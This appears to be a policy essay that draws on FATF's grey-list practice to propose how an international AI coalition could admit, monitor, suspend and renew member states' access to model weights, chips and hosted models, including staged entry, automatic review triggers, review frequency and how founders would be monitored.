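Poor countries have been on FATF's grey list more than their share of world finance would suggest. Ibekaku-Nwagwu (2026), an anti-corruption lawyer, writes in *FATF February 2026 Plenary* that FATF listed 22 of Africa's 54 states in the previous round, for about three years on average. She argues that these states often lacked money and skilled staff, not willingness, and that FATF should find out why a country is failing before listing it. The president of FATF said in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes assessed in least developed countries had a low rating, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. A test that nearly every country in a group fails is little help in identifying which governments are trying.

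FATF's defenders reply that corruption and organised crime take money from schools and hospitals in poor countries, so weak controls harm those countries too. Listing can also attract foreign aid for reforms, though the Basel Institute on Governance thinks the aid would do more good before a listing. FATF has accepted part of the criticism. Besides the 2024 changes, it agreed in October 2026 to introduce assessments tailored to low-capacity countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

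More than half of the countries on the grey list were in sub-Saharan Africa when the Basel Institute on Governance wrote about it, but only four of the current 18 are: Angola, Cameroon, Kenya and South Sudan. Most of the change came from African countries completing their plans. The new criteria can explain little of it so far, because they apply only to the new round of evaluations.

An AI coalition could likewise review members according to what they hold rather than how rich they are. A poor state that only uses models online could get more time and help than one that holds a copy of the weights.

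### Why suspension is weaker for AI

FATF can influence a country on its grey list because that country needs new loans and investment from outsiders every year. Those lenders and investors can become more cautious without any order from FATF.

A suspended partner state keeps the model weights it has received, and its engineers remember what they learned. The coalition could demand that the state delete the weights, but could not prove that no copy remained. Suspension might lead investors to put fewer data centres in the partner state, but no study has measured this effect, so the coalition could not rely on it.

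American fighter jets show how much the timing of delivery matters. Iran had received 79 F-14s before its 1979 revolution and was still flying some of them four decades later. Turkey lost its place in the F-35 programme in July 2019, after it took delivery of a Russian air defence system. Its first F-35s were still in the United States, where Turkish pilots were training, so the Americans kept them. Iran struggled to buy spare parts for its F-14s, but model weights don't wear out, so a state that had received them wouldn't need spare parts to keep using them.

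The coalition would still control whatever it had not yet delivered, such as newer models and more chips. This could give it strong leverage, because an old model loses commercial value as better ones appear. But the old model doesn't become less dangerous at the same rate. If it can help someone break into a power company's network, it can still do so a year later, unless the company has improved its defences.

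### Provisional entry in stages

FATF observes a country for a year before listing it. The coalition could place that year at the start of membership, before the new member has received anything it could keep. The stages in this table are illustrative.

| Stage | What the member receives | What it must show first | What suspension takes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional entry | Supervised online access for 12 months | Binding duties on developers, a regulator that can halt a release, and a right of inspection for the coalition | All further use, within minutes |
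| Chips | Advanced chips in registered data centres | A year of complete incident reports and a successful surprise inspection | Further shipments |
| Hosted models | Models on hardware in the country that the coalition controls | Experts hired to steal the weights have failed, or the member has fixed what they found | The models, unless someone has already copied them or the government seizes the hardware |
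| Full copy | Weights that the member can run and change itself | Several renewals without a serious failure | Nothing |

Even the first stage isn't completely safe, because users can collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate it. The coalition would therefore have to limit and monitor how much each member used the model.

Staged entry suits the many applicants about whom the evidence is good but not conclusive. An applicant with an 84% chance of real oversight barely qualified for limited entry and fell short of the 95% needed for full entry. Getting from 84% to 95% means multiplying the odds by about 3.6. Two independent pieces of evidence, each twice as common in real regimes as in those that exist only on paper, would be enough, and a year or two of provisional membership could supply them.

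A patient government could behave well just until it received the weights, so its good conduct would be weaker evidence than it looked. The coalition would also lose most of its leverage once it handed the weights over. This is a strong reason to stop at the third stage for most members. With hosted models, they could do nearly everything they could do with a full copy, except run the model without the coalition's consent.

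### Expiry dates

When its members can't agree, FATF generally leaves things as they are. In a coalition with the same rule, one government friendly to the state facing suspension could block the suspension for years. An expiry date reverses the default, because access ends unless members vote to renew it. FATF does something similar when a regional group agrees on a proposal, which the Plenary can then change only by consensus.

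A member could refuse to renew for unrelated reasons, as the European Commission did with the Swiss stock exchanges. Renewal should therefore need fewer votes than admission, and the assessors should publish their findings before the vote. The coalition could also let online access continue for a few months after an expiry, to give hospitals and companies that relied on a model time to replace it. It would stop supplying new weights and chips at once.

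Twelve months between renewals seems reasonable for a provisional member, and two or three years for one with a good record. Much shorter periods would keep the regulator busy preparing for renewals when it should be inspecting developers.

### Events that trigger a review

Oversight can also fail between expiry dates. FATF's procedures let the Plenary reopen a country's ratings if its compliance falls significantly, for example because a court has cut the authorities' powers or parliament has repealed an important law. Any delegation with direct knowledge of serious backsliding can nominate a country for review, without a new observation year. But FATF may decide not to act, and a government that wants good relations with the country has a reason not to nominate it.

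A coalition could make the first response automatic.

| Event | Immediate response | How the member can clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament repeals a required duty, or a court strikes it down | Hold new weights and chips | Show that another binding rule gives the same protection |
| The government dismisses the regulator's head, or leaves the post empty for 90 days | Hold new weights and interview the staff | Publish the reasons and show that the regulator still acts against developers |
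| The coalition learns of a serious incident that the member did not report | Hold new weights and trace who knew what, and when | Show that the regulator did not know, and has since penalised the developer |
| The member refuses or delays an inspection | Hold everything, including online access | Let the inspectors in |
| A developer in the country trains a much more capable model | Start a review, but hold nothing | Show that the regulator has tested the model |

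The event that triggers a hold may have a legitimate explanation. The head of the regulator may have been dismissed for taking bribes, or the law may have been repealed to make way for a stricter one. The coalition should therefore have to finish each review within a fixed time, perhaps 60 days, and then either lift the hold or give public reasons for keeping it. The EU had no such deadline after the US Supreme Court let the president dismiss FTC commissioners at will, and its assessment was still open months later.

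The coalition should hold deliveries when a member fails to report an incident. If it held them whenever a member reported one, members would soon stop reporting incidents.

### How often to review

FATF's six-year evaluation cycle is much too slow for AI, and so is the gap of up to four years that EU law allows between reviews of an adequacy decision. FATF is also slow to act on bad results. In 2026 it listed four countries, 17 to 20 months after it or a regional body had adopted their evaluations. A developer releasing a major model every six months would release about three during that delay and 12 during a full evaluation cycle.

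Repeating the whole assessment every few months would be impractical. If one assessment takes six people three months, or 1.5 person-years, assessing 20 members even once a year would occupy 30 people full time. Assessing them every three years would take ten. The members' own regulators may be short of the same specialists.

The coalition can save effort by checking each part of a regime as often as it is likely to change. Laws change rarely and in public, so the coalition need only review them when they change. Chips can be moved in a day, so inspectors should count them without warning several times a year. The coalition should review the regulator's tests whenever a developer in the country releases a much more capable model. A full assessment every two or three years could then concentrate on the regulator's independence, staffing and past cases, which take longest to judge.

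### Whether existing members face the same monitoring

FATF's rules are stricter for its own members than for other jurisdictions. A member that meets one of the four thresholds gets priority for review whatever the size of its financial sector. A member that doesn't complete its priority actions can receive a high-level mission, then a public statement, and may eventually lose its membership. FATF has put members on the grey list, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. But no G7 country has ever been on it, and none of the 18 jurisdictions now on it is a FATF member in its own right. The large members may have better systems, although American firms did badly when researchers posed as customers seeking shell companies. FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026, for publication in December.

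An AI coalition has a stronger reason to monitor its founders than its new members, because the founders probably have the most capable models. A founder could dismiss its regulator or repeal its law as easily as a new member could, and the damage might be greater. Founders may object that they would never have started the coalition if it could suspend them. They could still accept the same triggers, reviews and publication of findings as new members, since none of these takes away a model.

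The penalties would have to differ, though. Suspending the founder that trained the models would take nothing from it and might leave everyone else without access. The other members could take away its vote on new applicants and on the standard, as they would for a founder that misses its deadline to legislate. They may also control machines and parts that it needs for its chips. Agreeing in advance to withhold them after a serious failure would give the founder something to lose as well.
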